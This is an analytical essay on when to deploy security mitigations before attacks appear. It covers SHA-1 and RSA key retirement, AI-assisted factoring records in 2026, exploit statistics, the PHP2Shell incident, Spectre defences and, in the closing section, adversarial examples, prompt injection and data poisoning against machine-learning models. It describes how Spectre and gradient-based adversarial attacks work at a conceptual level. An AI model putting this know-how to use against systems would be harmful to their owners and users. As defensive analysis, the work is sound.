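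Defenders made better use of the warning about SHA-1. In 2005 Wang and colleagues showed that finding a collision should take about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the expected 2^80. NIST had already published a replacement, SHA-2, and later barred federal agencies from making new signatures with SHA-1 after 2013. Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, announced the first collision in February 2017. By then the main browsers had begun rejecting SHA-1 certificates from public websites.

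The change still took more than ten years. A contributor to the TLS mailing list thread *A closer look at ROBOT, BB Attacks, timing attacks in general* attributed this largely to certificates, because the hash used to sign them can't be changed in a backward-compatible way. NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) was still proposing a schedule for SHA-1's full retirement. Nobody has reported a criminal or a spy using a SHA-1 collision. This may be because SHA-1 was retired early, but SHA-1 collisions also take far more computation than MD5 collisions, which a laptop can find in seconds.

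### The keys nobody has factored

NIST retired 1,024-bit RSA keys without waiting for a demonstration, and the forecast behind its decision expected the attack too early. In 2005 it planned to end their use by 2010, because research suggested that someone would have broken them, or be close to it, by then. Barker and Roginsky (2011), in *Transitions*, explain why NIST then allowed signatures with these keys for another three years. No team factored a 768-bit number until December 2009. That took six months of computing, and the team thought 1,024 bits would be a thousand times harder. Barker and Roginsky expected it to be another six or seven years before anyone could realistically do it. Mozilla planned to drop root certificates with keys shorter than 2,048 bits at the end of 2013.

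As of December 2026, nobody had publicly factored a 1,024-bit key. The record reached 829 bits in February 2020 and stayed there for six and a half years. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

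Neither of them used a new mathematical method. Lu's AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, which cut the cost of the most demanding stage to about a tenth. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the total computing time at about 4,900 processor-days, worth about $414,000.

These figures suggest that factoring a 1,024-bit key should cost roughly $26 million at Lu's prices. The blog post *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, and NIST rates a 1,024-bit key at 80. Each extra bit of strength doubles the work, so the longer key should take about 64 times as much. A government could afford that, but most criminals could not. Weis considers 1,024-bit keys now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896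 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Ordinary computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys.

The work needed to attack RSA is also falling in other ways. In 2026, researchers in San Diego and at Inria, a French institute, forged a 1,024-bit RSA signature without factoring the key. TecnoAndroid's *RSA, firme falsificabili senza fattorizzare il modulo* reports that this took about 1,380 core-years (one core-year is a year's work for one processor core), whereas factoring the key would take at least 500,000. The method works only against a service that will sign arbitrary values, and the researchers had to send it more than four billion requests. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) described two further improvements. One lets attackers who want many keys of the same length share part of the work among those keys, so that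 each further 1,024-bit key takes one-thirtieth of the work it did before, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026).

NIST's first forecast was thus at least 16 years too early, and longer keys had no known benefit for a signature checked once in 2010. But a government that recorded traffic in 2010 and kept it could now pay to read whatever a 1,024-bit key protected. Retiring the keys early still looks right for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

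### Why the famous cases mislead

A list like the one above overstates how often predictions come true, because people remember the warnings that were followed by attacks such as BEAST, Lucky Thirteen and Flame. Warnings that came to nothing usually have no name or conference talk to remember them by, and nobody goes back to count them.

Selective memory can make warnings seem much more reliable than they are. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 warnings and 60 of the predicted attacks arrive. If engineers remember half of the warnings that came true and 1% of the rest, they will remember 30 that came true and about 9 that didn't. They will conclude that about 75% of warnings come true, when the real figure is 6%.

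One recent prediction will probably be forgotten in this way. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA at every key length. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had important results in codebreaking, and Elon Musk repeated the rumour. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported that the paper Anthropic published on 30 November, the one on post-quantum encryption described earlier, did not break RSA.

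People who rely on memory also undercount attacks, because they don't hear about successful defences or undetected spying. Flame, for example, went unnoticed for about two years. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the remembered cases suggest, but that is no reason to treat the famous ones as typical.

### How many published flaws attackers use

A fair sample of predicted attacks needs a list made before anyone knew which ones would happen. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities comes close, because it includes flaws whether or not anyone ever attacks them.

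FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which draws on attack data from several security companies. In 2024 FIRST and the research firm Cyentia reported that attackers had tried to exploit about 6% of all published vulnerabilities. The system's developers had earlier studied about 76,000 vulnerabilities from 2009 to 2018. They found published exploit code for about 13% and real attacks on about 5.5%, so more than half of the vulnerabilities with published exploit code had no recorded attack.

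The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which gives a much lower figure. At the end of 2025 it listed just under 1,500 of the more than 300,000 published vulnerabilities, or about half of 1%. CISA started the catalogue only in 2021, and it adds a flaw only if it has reliable evidence of attacks and there is a clear remedy. The EPSS data count attempts, many of which fail, so the true share of flaws that have led to damage could be below 6%. It could also be above half of 1%, because some victims don't report attacks.

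In the decision rule, p is one organisation's chance of being attacked in one year, while both percentages cover attacks on anyone at any time since publication. If a flaw has a 6% chance of ever being used against somebody, a particular company's yearly chance is far below the 4% at which the $100,000 mitigation in the earlier example breaks even. An unremarkable flaw in one product therefore does not justify spending that much on a special defence, but a defence against thousands of flaws at once, such as address randomisation or a memory-safe language, may easily be worth the money.

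EPSS also estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. Anyone can check these forecasts against what happened once the 30 days are over, so they avoid Herley's objection to claims that no observation could refute. However, the model is trained on past attacks on published flaws, so it cannot score a kind of attack that has never happened, and nobody keeps a catalogue of those. For a conjectured class of attack, the 6% figure is at best a reason to start with a low estimate and raise it for specific reasons.

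### Whether AI shortens the warning

Attackers were speeding up before AI models could write exploits. For flaws that attackers exploit, the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to 5 days in 2023, according to Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The research firm VulnCheck found that about 24% of newly exploited flaws in 2024 were attacked on or before the day they were published, and 29% in 2025. AI may have contributed to that increase, but it can hardly explain the drop in Mandiant's average up to 2023.

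Individual cases from 2026 suggest that defenders now have only hours once the details of an easy flaw are public. In March, attackers were using a flaw in the online-shop software Magento within hours of its disclosure (MacDonald, *Magento PolyShell*, 2026). In July, exploit tools for a WordPress flaw appeared within hours, and scanning followed immediately (Elastic, *wp2shell hits WordPress*, 2026). MacDonald's *Field Notes* reports that someone had been probing for a flaw in the server-management program cPanel for 17 days before cPanel's maker announced the flaw. These are also memorable cases, and they do not show how long attackers take on average.

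AI has a clearer effect on the earlier stage, between suspecting a weakness and demonstrating an attack. In each of the first six cases in the table, this stage took seven years or more. PHP had a weakness of this kind for two years, and then an audit with AI tools produced an attack in twelve days.

### PHP in October 2026

About 70% of websites use PHP. When a request uses up its allotted memory, PHP stops and jumps to a cleanup routine. If PHP was halfway through building a piece of data, the routine treats the unfinished data as complete. An attacker who can control that data can run commands on the server without logging in.

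A developer on the project saw signs of this problem in 2024, while fixing faults from an outside audit. Nobody knew of a way to attack it, so the team prioritized clearly dangerous problems. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) explains that each proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to extensions, and that the team could not agree on which fix to use. The team also feared the consequences of publishing a wrong fix, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work, had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

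The security company Calif began its audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. A consultant told ITPro, in *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, that Calif had used an AI model to build on the earlier bug. People still chose where to look. The team then made the fix its top priority and finished it in about ten weeks.

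Under the decision rule, waiting in 2024 was defensible if the chance of an attack was tiny. But an attack could have affected most of the web, and the team could have paid someone to find out whether one was possible, which would have cost less than a risky redesign. The models of staged investment support paying for this kind of information early. The project did so two years later, when AI had made the search faster for attackers as well.

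Website owners had far less notice than the maintainers. The identifiers of the two flaws leaked at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, before any patch was public. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, named after the nickname for the flaws, reconstructs the next 23 hours:

- At 19:30 the PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October.
- At about 20:00 Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies survived after it deleted the original.
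- At 03:59 Fastly, which filters web traffic, saw the first scan by a tool named after the flaws.
- At 07:41 the software supplier Chainguard released a version containing the fix, which attackers could study.
- By 14:00, when everyone else received the patch, more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools.

Amazon later found that someone had tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, three days before the leak, so the public warning reached most owners after the first attempt. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* also quotes the head of the network company Cloudflare, who counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and millions soon after it.

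Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reported that the EU's emergency response team advised organisations to consider disconnecting exposed applications until they could fix them. French public bodies and the University of Vienna took sites offline before the patch was released, and ITPro reported that Metropolitan Police sites, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia were also taken offline.

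Closing a site for a day is expensive, but the owner can reverse it and knows when it will end. If a day offline costs $20,000 and a takeover would cost $2 million, closing is worthwhile when the chance of a takeover that day is above 1%. When a video showed a working attack and no patch existed, an owner could reasonably have estimated a higher chance than that.

The attacks that followed were less effective than many had feared. On 24 October intruders ran commands 35 times on three decoy servers that the researcher Adel Karimi had set up to be vulnerable, according to Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026). CISA added both flaws to its catalogue on 26 October but listed no specific victims, as Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* noted. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly on firewalls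 whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet. To take full control, an attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

Quick patching cannot be the main reason for the small number. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) counted 32.5 million PHP services still running a vulnerable version nearly a week after the release. Of the services that revealed their version, only about a quarter had a fixed one. The count of vulnerable services is somewhat too high, because some Linux distributions repair PHP without changing its version number. Defenders usually lack such a comparison between protected and unprotected systems, and this one suggests that the attack was hard to carry out at scale. But neglected servers may also be less attractive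 targets, and their owners are less likely to notice an intruder. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later.

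## What mitigations cost, and whether they can be tested without an attack

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, so a defence against one particular flaw is rarely worth deploying unless its cost is low. A defender can measure most of that cost before any attack occurs, but it is harder to find out how much of the loss the defence would prevent, because there is no attack to test it on. Defences against Spectre, a family of attacks on processors, provide a long record of both the costs and the difficulty of measuring the benefit. Chip makers and software developers have been adding them since 2018, although there is little public evidence that any criminal or spy has used Spectre.

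### How Spectre works

Like Meltdown, Spectre exploits processors that run ahead of their checks, but the attacker first trains the processor to predict wrongly. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) describes a simple case. A piece of the victim's code checks that a position supplied by the caller lies within a list, reads the item there, and uses that item's value to choose which part of a second list to read. The attacker calls this code with valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then supplies a position outside the list that points to a secret elsewhere in memory. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret and loads the matching part of the second list into its cache. The processor discards the result when it detects the mistake, but the loaded part stays in the cache.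 The attacker then times a read of each part. The loaded part is the fastest to read, and its position in the second list reveals the secret.

A second variant makes the processor mispredict where a jump in the program will go, so that it briefly runs code the attacker has chosen. Both variants normally require the attacker to run his own program on the victim's machine. *Spectre Side Channels*, in the Linux kernel documentation, mentions ways to read data over a network, but rates them as low risk because they are difficult, slow and fragile. The danger is greatest where strangers' code shares a processor, as on a cloud server or in a browser that runs code from every website its user visits.

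### What the protection costs

Linux developers deal with the first variant by adding protective instructions wherever they find dangerous code in the kernel, but they do not guarantee they have found all of it. For the second variant, they replace risky jumps with a sequence that steers the processor's prediction into a harmless loop, or use newer hardware features that keep one program's predictions away from another's. Most of these mitigations add work each time the processor crosses a security boundary, such as when a program asks the kernel to open a file, so programs that cross often slow down most.

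Behrens measured how much the mitigations slowed programs on several generations of processors. In a test of kernel operations, they added more than 30% to the running time on older chips and less than 3% on newer ones, mainly because the newer chips no longer need some of the slowest mitigations. In a JavaScript test in Firefox, which was guarding against attacks that even the most recent processors still allowed, the overhead stayed at roughly 20% across the generations. A few programs that did heavy calculation inside a single process hardly slowed down.

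Early estimates varied just as widely. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) lists effects ranging from a 3% gain in speed to a 31% loss for the mitigations against one related attack. Overhead may fall further. In *Janus* (2026), a research prototype on an ARM chip, the instructions that guard against Spectre added an average overhead of 0.58%, although the whole framework added 8.17% before its designers optimised it.

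Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on servers, a leak would cost it $20 million, and the mitigations would prevent 90% of that loss. If they add 30% to the running time, the company needs about $3 million of extra servers a year, so the mitigations break even at a yearly attack chance of about 17%. If better hardware cuts the added running time to 3%, the break-even chance falls to about 1.7%. This can reverse the company's decision even if its estimate of the chance of an attack stays the same.

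### Attacks in the wild and in the laboratory

Someone once uploaded Spectre exploits to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. SecurityWeek reported that experts disagreed about whether this increased the danger. The upload proved that exploits were circulating, but not that anyone had used one on a victim. Cloudflare runs many customers' programs on shared servers, and researchers showed that it did not isolate these programs from each other well enough. According to The Hacker News, the company strengthened the isolation and found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

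Spectre attacks read memory without changing it, so a victim might never notice one. The absence of known attacks since 2018 is therefore stronger evidence that criminals haven't used Spectre than that spies haven't, because criminals would have had to sell or use what they stole.

Meanwhile, researchers have continued to demonstrate new attacks in the laboratory. Mitigations for Spectre's second variant clear or isolate the processor's predictions before the kernel relies on them. In *TONTOU* (2026), Trujillo and Yan showed that an attacker can corrupt the predictions again in the short gap between the clearing and the use. As MIT News explains, an ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the processor during that gap, and handling the interrupt corrupts the predictions. On a computer with an AMD Zen 2 processor, the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with about 92%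 accuracy, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Spectre v2 mitigations*. At that rate, copying a gigabyte would take almost six years, but copying a 100-byte password record would take about 18 seconds once the attacker had found it.

AMD and Intel both confirmed the behaviour. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reports that AMD and the Linux developers issued patches, but Intel did not think a fix was warranted. Intel's reasons, given in *TONTOU* (2026), were that its existing guidance already covered related attacks and that it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. The evidence against Intel's chips was also weaker, since the attack on them is more complex and depends on additional software.

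A second attack followed on 29 September, when the VUSec group in Amsterdam disclosed Branch Target Reuse (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). Some software writes new code while it runs and later reuses the same memory for different code. The processor may still hold predictions about the old code, which can make it jump to the wrong place in the new code. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* reports a leak of about 8 bytes a second on Intel processors, enough to extract the scrambled form of an administrator's password. Linux now clears the predictions when it reuses such memory.

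The researchers also got the technique to work in Firefox, but did not build a complete browser exploit. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, chose to focus on keeping websites in separate processes. According to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks*, clearing the predictions would probably have worked too, but it would have slowed the browser down.

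### Switching protections off

By September 2024, one file in the Linux kernel contained mitigations for about 15 processor flaws of this kind. AMD complained in *X86 Attack Vector Controls* (2024), a set of slides for a Linux conference, that "few people understand these bugs and when to worry about them." It proposed letting administrators choose mitigations by the kind of attacker they face instead of flaw by flaw. The controls were added in Linux 6.17, according to LinuxSecurity's *Fine-Tuning Security with Attack Vector Controls in Linux Kernel 6.17-rc2*. The table summarises the advice in the Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls*.

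| Route | What the attacker does | When an administrator can consider doing without protection |
|---|---|---|
| User to kernel | A program reads the kernel's memory | Nobody runs untrusted programs on the machine |
| User to user | A program reads another program's memory | Nobody runs untrusted programs on the machine |
| Guest to host | A virtual machine reads the memory of the system that runs it | There are no untrusted virtual machines |
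| Guest to guest | A virtual machine reads another's memory | There are no untrusted virtual machines, or only one machine in all |
| Cross-thread | A program or virtual machine spies on code that shares its processor core | Other measures keep untrusted code from sharing a core |

Linux leaves the protections on unless the administrator turns them off, except that it still lets programs share a core. Stopping some cross-thread attacks would require preventing this, which would noticeably reduce performance. When researchers find a new flaw, the developers assign it to the relevant attack routes, so administrators should rarely need to revisit their choice. They do have to be careful about which protections they combine. The kernel can reach all of the machine's memory, so turning off the protection between users and the kernel also exposes users to one another, even if the protection between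 users is still on.

An owner using these controls relies on a threat model rather than on how well researchers have demonstrated each attack. If a machine runs only its owner's programs, p is close to zero for most of these attacks, however well they work in a laboratory. But most people's computers also run strangers' code in the browser. According to the Linux kernel documentation, researchers have generally not shown that these flaws can be exploited from inside a browser. That part of the advice does depend on the lack of a demonstration, and the Firefox experiment partly provided one.

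In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company that publishes Ubuntu, removed some mitigations for everyone who installs Ubuntu's package of Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs run calculations on Intel graphics chips. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* reported a speedup of up to 20% and noted that Intel's own downloads already left these mitigations out. The protections in the kernel stayed in place.

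Security teams at Intel and Canonical reasoned that the kernel already dealt with Spectre, so a second layer of protection in the graphics runtime no longer justified the lost performance. The runtime would warn anyone whose modified kernel lacked the protection. According to Fudzilla, the proposal also said there were no known exploits. The decision is easy to reverse, since users can rebuild the package with one option changed. *Ubuntu disables Intel GPU security mitigations, promises 20% performance boost* reported that Canonical advised people with unprotected custom kernels to rebuild it this way.

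In *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, Schneier (2025) agreed with the decision because he thought the attacks were hard to get working and yielded little useful data, and that attackers had much easier ways to break in. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on his blog, objected that this assumes researchers have already found all the attacks of this type. The two attacks of 2026 partly support Robinson, because both got around the kernel protections that Intel and Canonical were relying on. But neither attack goes through the graphics software, so the mitigations that Ubuntu dropped would not have stopped them. Nobody seems to have reported any harm from the change, although an attack that only reads memory might leave no trace.

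### When the mitigation is the weak point

A mitigation can cause a slowdown, which a benchmark can measure, but it also adds code that can contain flaws. Horn (2020), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found an example in the Samsung Galaxy A50 phone. Samsung had added a security component called PROCA (Process Authenticator) to the phone's Linux kernel. It keeps track of each running process that started from one of a few approved programs. Horn could not tell what Samsung meant PROCA to achieve.

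PROCA identifies processes by number, but Linux can reuse a dead process's number for a new process before PROCA deletes the old record. Horn started an approved program, let it exit, and created new processes until one received the same number. PROCA then treated that process as the approved program. He also found that if two processes with the same number disappeared at once, PROCA could delete the same record twice. Between the two deletions, he could fill the freed memory with his own data, which let him read and change the kernel's memory. His exploit was unreliable, but when it worked, he could copy the phone's database of login tokens.

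Samsung's other protections for this situation guarded the kernel's records of which user each process belongs to, because attackers often alter those records to gain full control. Horn went straight to the database without altering them. He concluded that such protections stop only simple tools not adapted to Samsung phones, and that Samsung's engineers should have worked on keeping attackers out of the kernel instead.

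He also argued that changes like these make it harder to adopt newer versions of Linux. His exploit used a second flaw, which the Linux developers had fixed in 2018 but which was still in the phone's November 2019 software.

More recent evidence is more favourable to Samsung's hardening. Pazukhin (2026), in *From graphics driver to root shell*, found that on a Galaxy phone the simple ways to exploit access to the kernel's memory now crash the phone. He also analysed methods that real attackers had used to get past the protections. The hardening therefore makes an attack take more work but does not prevent it.

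The decision rule can account for Horn's objection by adding the losses a mitigation may cause to its cost. The $100,000 mitigation in the earlier example breaks even at a 4% yearly chance of attack. If its own code adds a 1% yearly chance of a different $5 million loss, its expected cost rises to $150,000 a year and the break-even chance of attack to 6%. This adjustment matters most for speculative hardening, because the extra code creates risk from the first day even if the attack never comes. Mitigations that remove code or switch off a service need less adjustment.

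### Retiring old defences

Mitigations also accumulate. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, warned that layers of Spectre protections could slow processors and still leave them vulnerable. The widely used protections cover only a small subset of the variants, and older ones remain popular although better designs exist. Herley explained the accumulation by arguing that no observation can prove a measure unnecessary. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, cite him and propose using a defence less often when the attack it was built for becomes rare.

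Katz and Livshits studied Snort, a program that compares network traffic with a list of signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. Between the end of 2007 and September 2016, Snort's maintainers added signatures much faster than they removed them. Scanning time grows roughly in proportion to the number of signatures, and each one can raise false alarms. Katz and Livshits collected the history of 40,884 signatures and used the 3,029 that had lasted at least a week and whose whole lifespan they could establish.

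The test used real signatures on simulated traffic. Detections of each attack started at about 500 a day and declined along a curve based on earlier research into real attacks. Every three days, the system recalculated what share of the traffic each signature should examine, given the relative harm of a false alarm and a missed attack. On average, it avoided about 20% of false alarms and missed about 12% of the attacks that the full set of signatures would have caught. That is roughly 9.2 million fewer false alarms and 8.1 million more missed attacks.

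Those averages would be a poor trade-off for most organisations, because a missed attack usually does much more harm than a false alarm. Katz and Livshits expect a company data centre, where misses are very harmful, to keep examining nearly everything. They see more potential benefit for home computers and large email services, where each user could choose how much risk to accept.

A harder problem for them is that an attack may have become rare because the signature makes it unprofitable, in which case attackers will return once the signature is gone. The count of attacks would look the same if the attack had become unprofitable for some other reason. Their calculation can lead to a signature being switched off altogether, but they suggest that in practice each one should keep examining at least a small share of traffic, and a larger share where an attack could do severe damage.

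Partial use also provides some of the missing evidence. If a signature examines one connection in ten, an attacker who tries 20 times will almost certainly get through, but he has an 88% chance of setting off at least one alarm. If alarms increase after the defender cuts back, the signature was probably deterring people, and the defender can restore it. Attackers who know about the system could deliberately use old attacks, but Katz and Livshits expect the rise in alarms to limit how long that works. Their simulation could not test this, because its attacks faded on a fixed schedule whatever the defender did.

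This method works for Snort because Snort logs attacks that match its signatures, but most Spectre mitigations keep no such record. A cloud company could turn them off on one server in a hundred and see nothing unusual for years, even if someone was reading its customers' memory.

### Dullien's rules

It would be better to find out whether a mitigation works before everyone has to pay for it. Thomas Dullien, a former Project Zero researcher who writes as halvarflake, often saw engineers justify mitigations by saying that they "raise the bar" for attackers. Nobody can check such a claim. In 2020 he set out what developers should do before they release a mitigation:

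1. Write a design document that says exactly what the mitigation will achieve, such as making it impossible to exploit three named past bugs reliably. If the aim is only to make attacks harder, give a figure, such as the number of months an exploit for a named bug should take.
2. Choose a few historical bugs and give an experienced exploit writer four to eight full working weeks to exploit them despite the mitigation.
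3. Review the code very strictly, especially in the kernel, and question any complexity that the design does not need.

Dullien expects most mitigations to fail the second step. He regards this as good news, because developers then spare everyone the cost of a mitigation with little benefit. If an expert costs $5,000 a week, a trial of four to eight weeks costs $20,000 to $40,000. A company that thinks a $100,000-a-year mitigation has an even chance of failing would save $50,000 on average in the first year alone. AI models may make such trials cheaper. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel produced exploits for about $1,279 each, so developers could try a mitigation against far more old bugs than one person could attempt in eight weeks.

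The rules also partly avoid Herley's problem, because one working exploit can refute the claim that a mitigation stops a particular bug. PROCA would have had trouble meeting the first rule, since even an expert who read its code could not work out its purpose. A strict reviewer might also have caught the double deletion, which came from a suspicious use of locks that Horn noticed in the code.

### When there are no historical bugs

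The second rule may be impossible to apply to an attack that nobody has carried out. Developers can still write down a precise claim about the mitigation, measure the slowdown it causes and search the new code for flaws. These steps can be enough to reject a mitigation, but they cannot show that it would stop the attack.

One substitute for a real attack is to give a tester whatever access the imagined attacker would have. Horn's work on the Samsung phone included a test of this kind. Once he could change the kernel's memory, he asked what the remaining protections would prevent, and found that he could still reach the login tokens. Samsung could have learned this before selling the phone, without needing a bug, by giving a tester the same access.

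Developers can also adapt attacks from a similar system. In August 2026, *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* reported tests of all the commercially available RISC-V processors that execute instructions out of order, and found them vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks. The researchers knew what to look for from years of attacks on Intel and ARM chips. Before then, nobody had demonstrated a complete Spectre attack on a commercial RISC-V processor, many people thought these processors were too simple to be vulnerable, and the Linux kernel had no protection for them.

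If no similar system exists, developers can plant an artificial bug and ask the tester to exploit it. This shows whether the mitigation stops the attack its designers imagined, but a real attacker may do something else. This problem remains even after real attacks have been published. The designers of the defences that Trujillo and Yan defeated had years of Spectre attacks to study, but still assumed that predictions would stay clean once the processor had cleared them.

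A passed test should therefore raise a developer's confidence less when the bug is artificial. Suppose a developer thinks a mitigation has a 50% chance of working, and a tester using historical bugs would defeat an ineffective mitigation 70% of the time. If the tester fails, the chance that the mitigation works rises to about 77%. If a tester using an artificial bug would defeat an ineffective mitigation only 20% of the time, the same result raises that chance to only 56%. A successful bypass is informative with either kind of bug, as long as the tester had no more access than a real attacker could get. Neither a pass nor a bypass helps to estimate p, because testers are paid to attempt the attack, while criminals attempt it only if they think it is worth the trouble.

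## Attacks on machine-learning systems that work in the laboratory

For more than a decade, machine-learning researchers have demonstrated attacks that criminals rarely seem to use. Some of these attacks have stayed in the laboratory, but one spread to the public internet within a week, so their histories are a good test of the advice to wait before deploying mitigations. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to cause a model to make a mistake. Prompt injection is text that an AI system reads as data but follows as an instruction. Data poisoning is the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data.

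### Adversarial examples

An image classifier turns a picture's pixel values into a score for each possible label. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate its gradient, which shows how the scores would change if each pixel value changed slightly. An attacker can use the gradient to find a small alteration, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model choose the wrong label. Researchers showed in 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness, and have since used similar methods against speech recognisers and malware detectors.

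In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, data poisoning or model theft by 2022, but nothing like that happened. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

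They also studied a commercial detector that recognises phishing pages by their appearance. In July 2022 its results were uncertain for 9,174 pages. The researchers went through about half of these, until they had found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector. The phishers had simply blurred, cropped or stretched a company's logo, or changed the style of its name. Criminals have used such tricks for decades, and none of them requires calculating a model's gradients.

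However, the researchers looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. An adversarial example good enough to make the detector confidently accept a page would not have been in the sample. It is also very hard to tell from a picture whether its maker used a gradient or guessed. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues addressed whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

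The economic explanation is more convincing than the search. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritize adversarial examples when detectors already missed so many attacks of more common kinds. Attackers also often can't get a model's weights, and may not even learn why an attempt failed. Facebook, for instance, checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity as well as forbidden content, and spammers it blocks usually can't tell which check caught them.

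Newer papers have not changed this picture much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but it cites Apruzzese's earlier work for this rather than a new search. Real attackers have used crude evasion for years, but as far as anyone knows, the gradient-based attacks that most researchers study have been carried out only in the laboratory.

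### Whether to pay for a robust model

A robust model is one that adversarial examples rarely fool. Developers usually try to make one by generating attacks during training and teaching the model to respond to them correctly. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations should not train models this way. It can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

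Their model of the trade-off is simple. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, q the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, and that all mistakes cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is better only if

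z < A × q

If the ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be right more than 94.05% of the time. Successful attacks often do more harm than ordinary mistakes, which changes the result a lot. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, the same loss of accuracy is acceptable when only about one input in 10,000 is an attack.

The accuracy loss can be much larger than one point. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) trained a robust version of a Google model that identifies file types. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when they trained the model to withstand changes to 10 bytes of a file, and to below 90% for 15 bytes. Even the 2-point loss is worthwhile only if at least about 2% of files are attacks, assuming all mistakes are equally harmful.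 An attacker could also defeat the robust version by changing more bytes than it was trained to withstand.

Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures outside the model. A company can require a credit card or a security key to use the model, so that each attempt costs the attacker something. It can retrain the model every few months, which makes old attacks less reliable. It can also have people carefully check a random sample of the model's answers. This last measure is especially useful for a defender deciding whether to wait, because it gives an estimate of q.

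In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Raff and colleagues apply this advice to eight reported cases. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a Chinese tax office's facial recognition, and took $77 million. The office could have asked for fingerprints or issued keys in person instead of making its facial recognition more robust. In another, attackers could take apart the antivirus program Cylance and find text that made it accept malware as safe. Raff and colleagues thought a robust model was one of the few real options in this case, because the company had to put its detector on customers' computers, where anyone could study it.

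They make further exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They want everyone else to include robustness in long-term plans too, because they expect adversarial examples to become the easiest attack once defenders have blocked the easier ones. The same prediction follows from the iterated weakest link model.

### A cheap defence for Gmail

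Raff and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to know everything about a model, because the attacker would normally have to break into the company first. An attacker did not need to break into Google to learn about the file-type model Gmail was using, because Google had published it, including its weights. Gmail used the model to choose which specialised scanner should examine an attachment, so an attacker who disguised a file's type could send it to the wrong scanner.

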